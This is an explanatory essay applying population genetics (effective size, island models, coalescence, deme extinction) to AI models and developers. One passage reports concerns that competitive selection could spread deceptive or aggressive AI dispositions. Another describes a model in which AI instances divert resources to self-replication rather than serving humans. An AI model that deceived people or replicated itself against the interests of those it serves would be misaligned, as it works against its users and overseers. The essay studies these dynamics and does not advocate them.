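# AI developers as islands: effective population size when a few lineages run in many copies

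## Many copies, few lineages: the question and the concepts it needs

Population genetics studies how the frequencies of inherited variants change in a population from one generation to the next. One of its basic quantities is the effective population size, $N_e$, which the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931. $N_e$ is the size of an ideal, unstructured population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate as the real one. It is usually smaller than the census size, the actual number of individuals. It can be much smaller when a population consists of local groups that often die out and are refounded by colonists from elsewhere.

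Large AI models are an extreme case for the question of effective size, because a developer trains a model once, saves it as a file, and runs as many copies as its hardware allows. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only for a narrow set of tasks. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of memory chips through 2027 to estimate capacity for tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models.

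All the copies of one model nonetheless come from one file, and the developer retires them more or less together when it releases a successor. Ten million copies can do ten million times the work of one, but they may not be a population of ten million in the evolutionary sense, where a variant would last as long among them as among ten million birds. In that sense, the population could be anywhere from one to ten million.

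### Files, copies and descent

A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network that training sets. The weights and the program that runs them determine how the model responds to an input, apart from some deliberate randomness in word choice. A copy, or instance, is one running model started from a given file of weights.

The number of copies depends on the counting rule. Li and Bye count one continuously running session as one agent, although a single loaded set of weights commonly serves many sessions at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so its population size measures compute. The choice of rule can change the census considerably without changing the copies' ancestry.

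A developer can also go on training an existing file on further data. The result is a fine-tune, a new file with a known parent. Many files can hide few ancestors in the same way that many copies do: according to Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the public repository Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, and most models in such repositories are fine-tunes, merges or distillations of a few foundation models. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.)

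In a release, a developer replaces its running copies with a new model. Releases correspond to generations in biology, and Lo and Zhao estimate that one cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year. A lineage is a series of models, each derived from the one before.

A new model can derive more than its weights from earlier models. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, also counts the architecture, the training recipe, the dataset and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads). On that view, a model that starts from random weights still has parents. It may take its data from one and its architecture from another, so two models can be closely related in one respect and unrelated in another. An $N_e$ for AI models therefore always refers to a particular inherited thing,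 much as different regions of a single genome can have different effective population sizes.

Copies of one file behave differently because they work on different tasks, with different instructions and different notes in memory. These differences resemble acquired traits more than inherited ones, since they normally end with the session, and they reach the next release only if the developer trains on the transcripts.

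### Drift and the loss of diversity

Drift is random change in the frequencies of variants that happens because each generation is a finite sample of the last. It is usually described with the Wright-Fisher model. The haploid version, in which every individual has a single parent, is the one that suits AI models.

Suppose a population of $N$ individuals produces $N$ offspring, each an identical copy of a parent picked at random. The same parent can be picked more than once, and the offspring then replace the parents. A variant with frequency $p$ among the parents has expected frequency $p$ among the offspring, but its actual frequency varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/N$. With probability $(1-p)^N$, no offspring carries the variant, and then only a new mutation or a migrant can bring it back.

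If one in ten individuals carries a variant, the variant has a 35% chance of vanishing in a single generation in a population of 10, but a negligible chance in a population of a million.

The usual measure of diversity is

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of variant $i$. It gives the probability that two random draws from the population carry different variants. $H$ is 0 when everyone is the same, 0.5 with two equally common variants, and 0.9 with ten.

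To see how drift wears $H$ down, pick two individuals from the new generation and look at their parents. With probability $1/N$ they have the same parent, and then they must match. Otherwise they have two different parents, and they differ exactly as often as two members of the old generation did. So each generation multiplies the expected diversity by $1 - 1/N$, and after $t$ generations

$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t.$$

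As another illustration, suppose two variants are equally common, so that $H_0 = 0.5$, and 20 generations pass. With $N = 10$, the factor is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and expected diversity falls to 0.06. With $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, the factor is 0.99998, and expected diversity stays close to 0.5. Expected diversity halves in under 7 generations in the small population and in about 693,000 in the large one. At Lo and Zhao's pace of three months to a year per generation, 20 generations take between 5 and 20 years, and 693,000 take at least 170,000 years.

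Whether drift matters for AI depends on the choice of $N$. We could ignore drift if each of a million running copies counted as an individual, but if the individuals are ten models, chance alone would remove most of the variation among them within a couple of decades.

A developer compares candidate models and releases the one that does best, so its choice isn't random. Drift still describes what happens to traits that the comparison ignores. Suppose two candidates differ in coding skill and also in some habit that nobody tested, such as how they react to an odd request. The developer chooses on coding skill and gets the winner's habit along with it, so the choice of habit is close to random. How close will vary, since some habits probably go together with the skills that developers do test.

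### Effective size as time to a common ancestor

The argument about shared parents also gives a convenient definition of $N_e$. The coalescence time of two individuals is the number of generations back to their most recent common ancestor. In an ideal population, two lines of descent meet with probability $1/N$ in each generation back, so the average coalescence time is $N$ generations. For a real population, we can therefore define $N_e$ as the average coalescence time, in generations, of two randomly chosen individuals.

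Any two copies of a single model started from the same file, at most one release ago, whether there are ten copies or ten million. By this measure, a developer that runs one model has an effective population of one.

Biologists call a milder form of this effect a bottleneck. When a population changes size over time, its effective size is the harmonic mean of its sizes in each generation, which depends mostly on the smallest sizes. For example, if a population has a million individuals for nine generations and ten individuals for one, its ordinary average size is about 900,000, but its effective size is about 100. A developer that starts all of its copies from one new file puts its population through a bottleneck of one at every release.

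Effective size can also be defined in ways that don't use coalescence time. One common definition is based on how far the frequencies of variants fluctuate. *Assessment of the Global Variance Effective Size of Subdivided Populations* (Hössjer, Laikre and Ryman, 2023) compares several definitions, including this one, and shows that they can disagree in subdivided populations, depending on how one weights the groups and over how long an interval one measures.

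### Demes, migration and replacement

The problem is no longer trivial when there are several developers, and it calls for the theory of subdivided populations. The theory's basic unit is the deme, a local group within a larger population. Here a deme is one developer or platform together with the copies it hosts. The theory needs only a few symbols.

| Symbol | In a natural population | Among AI developers |
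|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of demes | number of developers or platforms |
| $N$ | individuals per deme | copies per developer |
| $m$ | migration rate: the share of a deme's individuals whose parent lived in another deme | the share of a developer's new models, or of some inherited part of them, that comes from another developer |
| $e$ | replacement rate: the chance per generation that a deme dies out and colonists refound it | the chance per release that a developer's lineage ends and one from elsewhere takes over |
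| $k$ | number of founders of a refounded deme | number of source models behind the new lineage |
| $s$ | selective advantage of a variant | how much more often developers and users copy, keep or build on models that carry the trait |
| $N_e$ | effective size of the whole population | the same, across all developers |

Migration between developers can be partial. If one developer trains on text that another's model wrote, heritable material has crossed between demes, though perhaps only a little. Open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify, let a developer copy a whole model at once.

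Replacement happens when a developer drops its earlier work and builds its next model on someone else's open weights. The old lineage ends and a new one colonizes the deme, even though the company keeps its name and customers. In an ordinary release, the developer builds the successor on its own earlier work, so the lineage continues.

The remaining quantity, $F_{ST}$, measures how far the demes have diverged, as the share of the total variation that lies between them. It is 0 when the demes are all alike and 1 when each is uniform inside but they differ from one another. Suppose there are two developers of equal size and a trait with two forms, and 90% of copies at the first developer have form A, compared with 10% at the second. Within each developer $H$ is 0.18, and in the two pooled together it is 0.5. The difference, 0.32, is the variation between developers, so $F_{ST}$ is 0.32/0.5,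 or 0.64. If every developer ran one model and each model had its own form of the trait, $F_{ST}$ would be 1.

### AI models as evolving populations

Several groups of researchers have already treated AI models as a population that evolves. In 2025, researchers studying the risks of many interacting AI agents distinguished two processes that are both called selection. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, resembles the development of a single organism. The decisions of developers, customers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban come closer to natural selection. The researchers worried that if developers select systems for beating rivals, for instance, deceptive or aggressive dispositions could spread without anyone wanting them.

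Dalla Riva makes the same separation and turns it into a formal claim that the units of selection are whole trained models and their lineages. The claim requires four conditions: new models inherit substantial structure from older ones, lineages vary in what they pass on, success in deployment raises a model's chance of having descendants, and that success depends on how the whole model performs. If parents also leave offspring in proportion to a stable fitness, the process reduces to a Wright-Fisher model with selection and mutation. Dalla Riva ran such a population with very small language models and found a weak but persistent tendency toward models that lose less of the information their tasks require.

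It is uncertain how far this carries over to the industry, and Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for the laboratory populations than for commercial markets. The reduction fails if a model's fitness depends strongly on which other models are around, or if the tasks change quickly, and both seem likely in a market where firms respond to each other's products. Dalla Riva lists borrowing between laboratories among the harmless departures from the assumptions, since it only speeds up the search for better models. That is reasonable when studying where selection leads, but borrowing harms diversity because it is a form of migration, which makes demes alike.

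Other authors apply the same mathematics to smaller units. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies text that models write and later models learn from. In the simplest case, where a model tracks only how often each word occurs, Riis proves that this reuse is exactly Wright-Fisher drift, with words as the individuals. The result also shows how an effective size can exceed the number of words generated. If each generation replaces only a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus with $M$ newly generated words, the variance of a word's frequency is $\alpha^2 p(1-p)/M$, the same as in an ideal population of size $M/\alpha^2$. For example, if 120,000 new words replace half the corpus, the effective size is 480,000. Gilestro builds a broader population-genetic framework, with merging as sex and fresh real data as immigration, but the individuals there are the samples a model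 trains on. Neither $N$ measures the number of running copies.

Lo and Zhao treat the running instance as the individual, and their model shows how much can depend on that choice. Each instance either serves humans and replicates less, or devotes all its resources to replicating. Occasionally, a failure of shared weights or infrastructure hits a whole lineage at once, and humans preferentially restore the instances that served them. A lineage that mixes the two behaviors can then outgrow a lineage that uses only one.

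For example, suppose shocks hit half of all cycles, a serving instance leaves 1 successor in every cycle, and a selfish one leaves 3 in normal cycles and none after a shock. A lineage with a quarter of its instances selfish multiplies by 1.5 in normal cycles and by 0.75 in shocks, which compounds to about 6% growth per cycle. But this works only if the instances choose independently. If they all turn selfish together in one cycle out of four, the lineage dies out the first time a shock hits a selfish cycle. Lo and Zhao note that whether mixing the two behaviors helps depends on what counts as an individual, and they assume independence for their main results. They also assume each lineage is infinitely large, which rules out drift within it.

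The island picture adds an effective size, $N_e$, for the whole population, calculated from the number of developers and the transfers between them. Two copies at the same developer usually share an ancestor at the last release, while two copies at different developers share one only as far back as the last time weights, data or a whole lineage moved from one ancestral line to the other. Rare exchange makes that date earlier and raises $N_e$, while frequent replacement of one developer's lineage by another's makes it later and lowers $N_e$. As long as each developer starts its copies from one file, going from ten million copies to a billion does not change the date.

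## Wright's island model: what migration alone does

The simplest theory of a divided population includes only drift and migration, leaving out selection and the death of demes. It goes back to Wright (1931), *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*. Wright came to the subject from livestock. *Wright's Hierarchical F-Statistics* (Uyenoyama, 2024) recounts how the measures that became $F_{ST}$ grew out of work on the pedigrees of inbred British Shorthorn cattle.

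In a later lecture, *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, Wright (1942) gave a formula for the effect of migration. If a variant has frequency $q$ in a deme and $q_t$ in the whole species, and a share $m$ of the deme consists of immigrants drawn at random from the species, then migration changes $q$ by $-m(q - q_t)$ per generation. Each generation, migration therefore closes a fraction $m$ of the gap between the deme and the species. At $m = 0.1$, the gap halves in about seven generations. Drift keeps reopening the gap because each deme draws its own finite sample of parents. How different the demes end up depends on the balance between migration and drift.

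The model's assumptions are strong. All demes have the same size $N$, and they all send out and take in migrants at the same rate $m$. A migrant is equally likely to come from any other deme, regardless of distance. No variant has an advantage over another. Demes never go extinct, and the population has reached equilibrium. Wright assumed infinitely many demes, but the version with a finite number $n$ is almost as simple and better suits an industry with few developers.

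### Following two lineages back

Tracing the ancestors of two individuals backward in time is easier than tracking the frequencies of variants forward, and Slatkin (1991) does this in *Inbreeding coefficients and coalescence times*. Slatkin's formulas are for diploid organisms, so we replace $2N$ with $N$ here.

Start with two individuals from different demes. Each has a chance $m$ that its parent lived elsewhere, which makes a chance of $m/(n-1)$ for any particular other deme. The two lineages end up in the same deme one generation back if either of them came from the deme where the other one is. Since there are two ways for this to happen, the chance is about

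$$\frac{2m}{n-1}.$$

(Both could also have come from the same third deme, but that requires two migrations at once and is rare when $m$ is small.) So the two lineages take $(n-1)/(2m)$ generations on average to meet. Meeting only puts them in the same deme. They still have to find a common ancestor there, which takes as long as it would for any two individuals from one deme. Write $T_w$ for the mean coalescence time of two individuals within a deme and $T_b$ for two individuals from different demes. Then

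$$T_b = \frac{n-1}{2m} + T_w.$$

Now take two lineages in the same deme. In each generation back, they have the same parent with probability $1/N$, and one of them leaves the deme with probability of about $2m$. The wait until one of these things happens is $N/(1+2Nm)$ generations on average. In a share $2Nm/(1+2Nm)$ of cases, it is a departure, and then the lineages are in different demes and need another $T_b$ generations. So

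$$T_w = \frac{N}{1+2Nm} + \frac{2Nm}{1+2Nm}\,T_b.$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$T_w = N + 2Nm \cdot \frac{n-1}{2m} = nN, \qquad T_b = nN + \frac{n-1}{2m}.$$

$T_w$ does not depend on the migration rate. Two members of the same deme have their most recent common ancestor $nN$ generations back on average, as they would if the whole population of $nN$ individuals mixed freely. One might expect an average nearer to $N$, since isolated demes resemble small populations.

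The middle expression for $T_w$ shows why they don't. Lineages leave the deme at a rate proportional to $m$, and separated lineages stay apart for a time proportional to $1/m$. If migration becomes ten times rarer, a tenth as many pairs get separated but each separation lasts ten times as long, so the two effects cancel exactly. Barton, in *Identity and coalescence in structured populations*, calls this a "remarkable invariance" and notes that it holds for many patterns of migration besides Wright's, as long as migration by itself doesn't change the overall frequencies of variants.

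The average is a bit misleading, though, because the typical pair in an isolated deme is closely related, and a few pairs with extremely distant ancestors raise the mean to $nN$. For example, with 8 demes of 100 individuals and $m = 0.0001$, about 98% of pairs within a deme find a common ancestor before either lineage leaves, after 98 generations on average. The other 2% take almost 36,000 generations on average, which brings the mean for all pairs to 800.

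### From coalescence times to $F_{ST}$ and effective size

Two individuals differ in some trait if a mutation has occurred on either line since their common ancestor. If mutations are rare and occur at rate $\mu$ per generation, the chance of this is about $2\mu$ times the coalescence time. Expected diversity is therefore proportional to the mean coalescence time, both within a deme and in the population as a whole. Let $T$ be the mean coalescence time for two individuals drawn at random from the whole population. $F_{ST}$ is the share of total diversity that lies between demes, so

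$$F_{ST} = \frac{T - T_w}{T},$$

and the mutation rate cancels.

Two random individuals come from the same deme with probability $1/n$, so

$$T = \frac{1}{n}T_w + \frac{n-1}{n}T_b = nN + \frac{(n-1)^2}{2mn}.$$

Substituting this into the expression for $F_{ST}$ gives

$$F_{ST} = \frac{1}{1 + 2Nm\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2}.$$

With many demes, the squared factor is close to 1 and the formula simplifies to $1/(1+2Nm)$. The diploid version, $1/(1+4Nm)$, is more common in biology.

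Some books have the factor $n/(n-1)$ without the square. Takahata and Nei (1984), in *FST and GST Statistics in the Finite Island Model*, show that two definitions of $m$ are in use. In the one used here, every migrant comes from another deme. In the other, migrants come from a common pool that includes the deme's own contribution, so with 8 demes one "migrant" in eight returns to the deme it came from. The two versions of the formula agree once $m$ is converted from one definition to the other.

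The effective size takes no further work, since the definition in use here makes it equal to $T$. Because $1 - F_{ST} = T_w/T$, and $T_w = nN$,

$$N_e = \frac{nN}{1 - F_{ST}}.$$

Wright gave this formula in 1943. Nei and Takahata (1993), in *Effective Population Size, Genetic Diversity, and Coalescence Time in Subdivided Populations*, knew of no one who had used it since, probably because Wright had not made clear which value of $F$ to use. They supplied the value for a finite number of demes and showed that the coalescence argument gives the same result as Wright's original argument, which was based on fluctuations in frequency.

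Here is an illustration with 8 demes of 100 individuals, a census of 800:

| $m$ | Migrants per deme per generation ($Nm$) | $T_w$ (generations) | $T_b$ (generations) | $F_{ST}$ | $N_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 800 | 835 | 0.04 | 831 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 800 | 1,150 | 0.28 | 1,106 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 800 | 35,800 | 0.97 | 31,425 |

Dividing the population into demes barely changes the effective size when each deme receives ten migrants per generation, but when each receives only one migrant every hundred generations, the effective size is 39 times the actual number of individuals.

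Nei and Takahata checked their formula by simulation, with 5,000 runs for each setting, and their settings include these three. For eight demes, the simulated coalescence times convert to effective sizes of 1.04, 1.38 and 38.8 times the census, while the formula gives 1.04, 1.38 and 39.3. Coalescence times varied widely between individual pairs, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean, or larger, in all three settings.

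### How isolation preserves variety

The effective size $N_e$ can be larger than the census size because it measures how slowly chance removes variation, and isolation slows that removal.

Wright's argument about fluctuations makes the reason visible. Drift can change the frequency of a variant in a deme only if the deme still contains more than one variant. Once a deme is uniform, every parent is the same and it makes no difference which of them reproduce. On average, the variation within demes is a share $1 - F_{ST}$ of the total, so the overall frequency $p$ of a variant fluctuates with variance

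$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-F_{ST})}{nN}$$

per generation. An ideal population of size $N_e$ would have $p(1-p)/N_e$. Setting the two equal gives Wright's formula. When $F_{ST}$ is 0.97, nearly all the variation is between demes, where drift can't get at it until a migrant arrives.

In the extreme case of no migration, each of eight demes loses variants until one is left, and different demes often keep different ones. If all eight keep different variants, two individuals from the same deme never differ, so local diversity $H$ is 0. Two individuals drawn from the whole population differ with probability 7/8, so total diversity is 0.875. Total diversity can't fall further, and $N_e$ is infinite. The population has lost all other variants but will keep these eight for as long as the demes last.

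So a population can have a large $N_e$ but very little variety in any one deme. Someone who dealt with only one deme would see the same variant over and over. The large $N_e$ also doesn't protect a new variant that arises inside one deme. That variant is subject to the drift of a population of 100, and will probably vanish within a few generations. A later section covers variants that have an advantage.

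Without new mutations, even this arrangement is temporary if there is any migration. Hössjer, Jorde and Ryman (2013), in *Quasi equilibrium approximations of the fixation index under neutrality*, point out that one variant eventually takes over every deme, after which $F_{ST}$ has no meaning. Until then, usually for a very long time, $F_{ST}$ fluctuates around the value given by the formula, and it fluctuates more when there are few demes. Takahata and Nei warn that a value from a single gene is subject to large chance error and recommend averaging over many genes. The same applies to measuring $F_{ST}$ among a handful of developers from one trait.

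### One migrant per generation

In the formula for $F_{ST}$, deme size and migration rate appear only as the product $Nm$, the number of migrants a deme receives per generation. A deme of 100 with a migration rate of 1% and a deme of ten million with a rate of one in ten million each receive one migrant, so both have the same $F_{ST}$.

One migrant per generation matters as much in a deme of ten million as in a deme of a hundred, because larger demes drift more slowly. Drift within a deme works at rate $1/N$, and migration separates the ancestry of any two members at rate $2m$, so the ratio of migration to drift is $2Nm$. A deme that is 100,000 times larger needs a migration rate only 1/100,000 as high to offset its drift, which comes to the same number of migrants.

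Wright noticed this in 1931, and remarked that demes receiving fewer than one migrant every other generation tend to become uniform by chance, whatever their size. Conservation biologists turned the observation into a rule of thumb. In *The one-migrant-per-generation rule in conservation and management*, Mills and Allendorf (1996) state that one migrant per generation into each subpopulation is enough to keep the loss of variation there small, while still letting the subpopulations diverge in how common each variant is. With many demes and diploid organisms, one migrant per generation gives an $F_{ST}$ of 0.2. For haploid individuals, it gives 1/3, because each migrant carries one copy of every gene instead of two, so it takes two migrants to get to 0.2.

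*The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators* applies the rule to anything that copies itself, not only animals. The article compares the rule to the Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium and describes it as true in itself, with much of the later research examining the conditions under which it fails.

One of those many conditions concerns what counts as a migrant. The $N$ in the formula is the effective size of a deme, which in animals is usually far below the number of individuals. Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, put the average ratio of effective to actual size at about 10%, so it takes roughly ten actual migrants to have the effect of one ideal migrant. The required number then also depends on deme size. Vucetich and Waite (2001), in *Migration and inbreeding*, calculate that when the ratio is 0.1, the number of migrants needed to hold inbreeding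 at 0.2 rises from 4 to 8 as the population grows from 9 to 60.

Fluctuating populations need still more migrants, since their effective size depends mostly on the years when they are smallest. Vucetich and Waite (2000) examined a sample of 44 animal populations in *Is one migrant per generation sufficient for the genetic management of fluctuating populations?* and found that about 60% fluctuated enough to need more than 10 immigrants per generation, and about a quarter needed more than 20. Mills and Allendorf had already recommended at least one migrant per generation and up to ten.

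The rule also covers less than its users often assume. It describes the average frequencies of variants once the population has settled, and *Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events* stresses that it doesn't predict whether a given variant will be present in a deme. This limitation matters most for rare variants, which can be missing from most demes without changing $F_{ST}$ much.

Then there is the time the population needs to settle. Whitlock and McCauley give a formula for how long $F_{ST}$ takes to get halfway to a new equilibrium, which in haploid form is

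$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln\left[(1-m)^2\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\right]}.$$

For example, a deme of 100 that receives one migrant per generation gets halfway to its equilibrium $F_{ST}$ in 23 generations. A deme of ten million that receives one migrant per generation has the same equilibrium but takes 2.3 million generations to get halfway there. Even at one release every three months, that is more than half a million years. An equilibrium formula is therefore useful for AI developers only if the relevant $N$ is small or $m$ is large.

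### When demes are unequal or far apart

Whitlock and McCauley call these assumptions the "Fantasy Island model" and go through what happens as each one fails. They criticize the common practice of measuring $F_{ST}$ and solving the formula for the number of migrants. This works badly even when the model holds. They simulated a typical study, with five genes from 50 individuals in each of ten demes, where the true number of migrants was 50 per generation. The middle 95% of estimates ran from 11 to 283.

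Estimates of migration from $F_{ST}$ are even less accurate when demes receive different numbers of migrants. Suppose that, in a large number of haploid demes, half receive ten migrants per generation and the other half receive almost none. $F_{ST}$ is about 0.05 in the well-connected half and close to 1 in the isolated half, so it averages 0.52. Solving for migration from that average gives fewer than half a migrant per generation, although the true average is five. They conclude that $F_{ST}$ is an excellent measure of how different demes are but a poor guide to how much migration occurs between them.

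Obstacles to exchange generally raise $N_e$, and distance is one of them. Wright conceded in the 1941 lecture that real immigrants come mostly from neighboring populations, and so bring in less that is new than their number suggests. Slatkin works out the case of demes in a ring, where each migrant moves only one step. Two lineages that start $i$ steps apart then take $i(n-i)/(2m)$ generations to meet. With eight demes and $m = 0.01$, neighbors need 350 generations, the same as any two demes in the island model, but demes on opposite sides of the ring need 800. The coalescence time within a deme stays at $nN$. So for $N = 100$, the effective size of the whole ring is 1,325, compared with 1,106 for the islands.

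One-way migration has the opposite effect. The invariance of $T_w$ requires that demes contribute equally in the long run. Suppose instead that one of the eight demes sends migrants to the other seven, which send none to it or to each other. Traced backward, every lineage that leaves its deme enters the source and stays there. Two individuals in the source have a common ancestor 100 generations back on average, instead of 800. With $m = 0.01$ and $N = 100$, the average coalescence time over all pairs in the population falls to about 228 generations, a little over a quarter of the census of 800, even though no deme has died and there is no selection.

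Wakeley (2001), in *The coalescent in an island model of population subdivision with variation among demes*, analyzes the general case of unequal demes. Ancestral lineages tend to collect in demes that contribute more than their share of migrants or take in few, and common ancestors tend to be found in small demes. Blythe, in *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift*, applies the same kind of analysis to how a trait spreads, mainly in language, where a new pronunciation can spread among speakers by the same mathematics as a neutral gene. If migration is balanced, a variant's chance of taking over depends only on how common it is, not on where it starts. If nearly all lineages trace back to one deme, a variant that fills that deme is almost certain to take over everywhere, even if it is no better than the alternatives. A developer whose models and data everyone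 else borrows from could be in that position.

### Independent parents and immortal demes

The $1/N$ in the derivation is the chance that two members of a deme have the same parent. The chance is this low only if individuals reproduce independently and are all equally likely to leave offspring. Animals violate this assumption, which is one reason their effective size is often around a tenth of the census. Copies that a developer starts from one file violate it completely. The formulas can still apply to them, but $N$ has to be replaced by a number much closer to the number of files than to the number of copies.

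Effective sizes far above the census size also depend on demes that never die out. At the lowest migration rate in the table, two lineages from different demes took 35,800 generations to reach a common ancestor, and the model assumes that the demes persist throughout. Slatkin was uneasy about this assumption because real populations may not keep the same structure for nearly that long.

Nei and Takahata thought some do. Female macaques rarely move between troops, and the DNA that passes only from mother to offspring differs much more between troops than within them. But in species such as the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the fruit fly *Drosophila*, local populations often die out while others multiply rapidly, so the effective size can be much smaller than the census size.

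## When demes die and are refounded

Many local populations last only a few generations before they die out and colonists from elsewhere replace them. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, added this turnover to Wright's island model. In each generation, a share $e$ of the demes goes extinct and $k$ founders refill each empty site. Slatkin assumed that the new deme grows to the full size $N$ within the same generation, which may be roughly right for species that often lose and regain local populations.

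The results depend on where the founders come from, and Slatkin compared two extremes. In the migrant pool model, each founder is drawn at random from the whole population. In the propagule pool model, all $k$ founders come from a single deme (a propagule is a group of colonists that settles together). The formulas below are haploid versions of Slatkin's diploid ones.

### Few founders from one source

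Two members of a deme newly refounded by $k$ founders descend from the same founder with probability $1/k$, in which case they must match. Otherwise they differ as often as two different founders did. A new deme therefore starts with a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the diversity of the group that supplied the founders. That group is the whole population in the migrant pool model and a single deme in the propagule pool model.

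The difference grows with repeated refounding. A deme founded by two members of the migrant pool starts with half the diversity of the whole population, however often its site has been empty before. When both founders come from one deme, the new deme starts with half of that deme's diversity, and that deme may have been founded the same way. After ten such foundings in a row, less than a thousandth of the original diversity is left, unless migrants or mutations have restored some. In either model, a deme with a single founder starts with no diversity.

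Refounding can make demes more or less alike. When founders come from the migrant pool, $F_{ST}$ among new demes is $1/k$, because two members of a new deme are closely related only if they share a founder. Among old demes it is $1/(1+2Nm)$, the value under migration alone. Refounding therefore makes demes more alike if

$$k > 1 + 2Nm,$$

which is approximately the haploid form of a condition that Slatkin derived. With demes of 100 and a migration rate of 1%, four founders are enough. When all the founders come from one deme, refounding always raises $F_{ST}$, since they bring along the relatedness that already existed in their old deme.

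Slatkin also found that extinctions always reduce differentiation in a closed population, where all migrants and founders come from the demes themselves. This seems to contradict the previous paragraph, but Slatkin's measure was the effective number of variants in the whole population, which follows total diversity. $F_{ST}$ is only a share of that diversity, so it can rise while total diversity falls.

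Replacing dead demes lowers the total effective size even when each new deme has many founders. Suppose replacement is as common as migration, both are rare, and enough founders arrive to fill each new deme. If demes are large enough to receive many migrants per generation, then by Slatkin's formulas the effective size is about three quarters of the census size in the migrant pool model and half in the propagule pool model. It is much lower still when new demes have few founders.

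### Lines that exchange no migrants

In 1980 the geneticists Takeo Maruyama and Motoo Kimura analyzed a population of $n$ asexual haploid lines in which replacement is the only connection between demes. In each generation, each line dies out with probability $e$, and a branch of another line, picked at random, replaces it.

We can trace two individuals from different lines back in time. In any given generation, the first individual's line is a new replacement with probability $e$, and if so, it branched from the second individual's line with probability $1/(n-1)$. The second line is equally likely to have branched from the first. The two lineages therefore end up in the same line with probability $2e/(n-1)$ per generation, or about $2e/n$ when there are many lines, so the average wait is about $n/(2e)$ generations.

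From then on they stay together, because nobody migrates and a replacement copies from only one line. They still need a common ancestor within the line, which takes $\tilde N$ generations on average, where $\tilde N$ is the harmonic mean of the line's size over time. The sum of the two waits is the effective size:

$$N_e \approx \tilde N + \frac{n}{2e}.$$

With few lines, two random individuals have a noticeable chance of belonging to the same line already, and the second term becomes $(n-1)^2/(2ne)$.

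As before, bottlenecks dominate the harmonic mean. Suppose a line has a single member in one generation out of ten, at random times, and a million members in the other nine. Then

$$\tilde N = \frac{10}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{9}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 10.$$

The lineages of any two members meet in the one survivor of the latest bottleneck, if not sooner, so $\tilde N$ is the average time since that bottleneck. This holds even if the good generations have a billion members.

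Each refounding is also a bottleneck. If a line normally has $N$ members and each refounding reduces it to $k$, then $1/\tilde N$ is about $1/N + e/k$, so $\tilde N$ cannot exceed $k/e$ however large $N$ is. For example, suppose there are 100 lines of a million members each, with $e = 0.05$ and $k = 1$. Then $\tilde N$ is about 20 and $n/(2e)$ is 1,000, so the population of 100 million has an effective size of about 1,020.

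Maruyama and Kimura defined $N_e$ through diversity, as the size of the ideal population that would keep the same diversity at mutation rate $\mu$. That definition adds a third term:

$$N_e = \tilde N + \frac{n}{2e} + \frac{n\tilde N\mu}{e}.$$

It follows from the same two waits. Two individuals from different lines match if no mutation occurs during either wait. The probability of no mutation is $1/(1 + n\mu/e)$ before their lineages come together and $1/(1 + 2\tilde N\mu)$ between then and their common ancestor. In an ideal population, two individuals match with probability $1/(1 + 2N_e\mu)$. Setting this equal to the product of the other two probabilities and solving for $N_e$ gives all three terms.

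The third term is negligible if either $2\tilde N\mu$ or $n\mu/e$ is far below 1. It doesn't arise when $N_e$ is defined by average coalescence time, as it is here, because that average doesn't depend on mutation.

### Demes that contribute unequally

A deme that dies out leaves nothing to later generations, while the deme that refounds it contributes twice. Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, covered this and many other cases with one general formula. Let $\upsilon_i$ be the eventual contribution of the individuals in deme $i$ to the whole population, scaled so that the average over demes is 1. Then

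$$N_e = \frac{1}{\left(1 + \mathrm{Var}(\upsilon)\right)\left\langle \dfrac{1 - F_{ST,i}}{n N_i}\right\rangle},$$

where $N_i$ is the size of deme $i$, $F_{ST,i}$ is that deme's own value of $F_{ST}$, and the angle brackets mean an average that weights each deme by $\upsilon_i$. If all demes are the same size and contribute equally, the variance is 0 and the formula turns into Wright's $nN/(1 - F_{ST})$.

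At the other extreme, suppose that one of eight demes of 100 is the source of all migrants and takes in none. Its $\upsilon$ is 8 and the other demes' is 0, so the variance is 7 and $N_e$ is 100, the size of the source deme. With 1% migration, the average coalescence time was about 228 generations, because it includes the time lineages take to get back to the source. Whitlock and Barton's formula gives the rate at which the population loses variation in the long run, and by then all ancestry traces back to the source.

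Contributions can also be unequal by luck, with a different set of demes doing well each time. Whitlock (1999), in *Neutral additive genetic variance in a metapopulation*, gives the formula for demes of equal size whose success in one generation has no bearing on the next. In haploid form,

$$N_e = \frac{nN}{(1+V)(1-F_{ST}) + N F_{ST} V \frac{n}{n-1}},$$

where $V$ is the variance among demes in their contribution to the next generation, again with a mean of 1.

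In the second part of the denominator, $N$ multiplies $V$, so a little unevenness goes a long way in large demes. For example, take 100 demes of 1,000 with an $F_{ST}$ of 0.2:

- If all demes contribute equally, $N_e$ is 125,000.
- With $V = 0.01$, which means that contributions typically vary by 10%, it is about 35,000.
- With $V = 0.1$, it is about 4,700.

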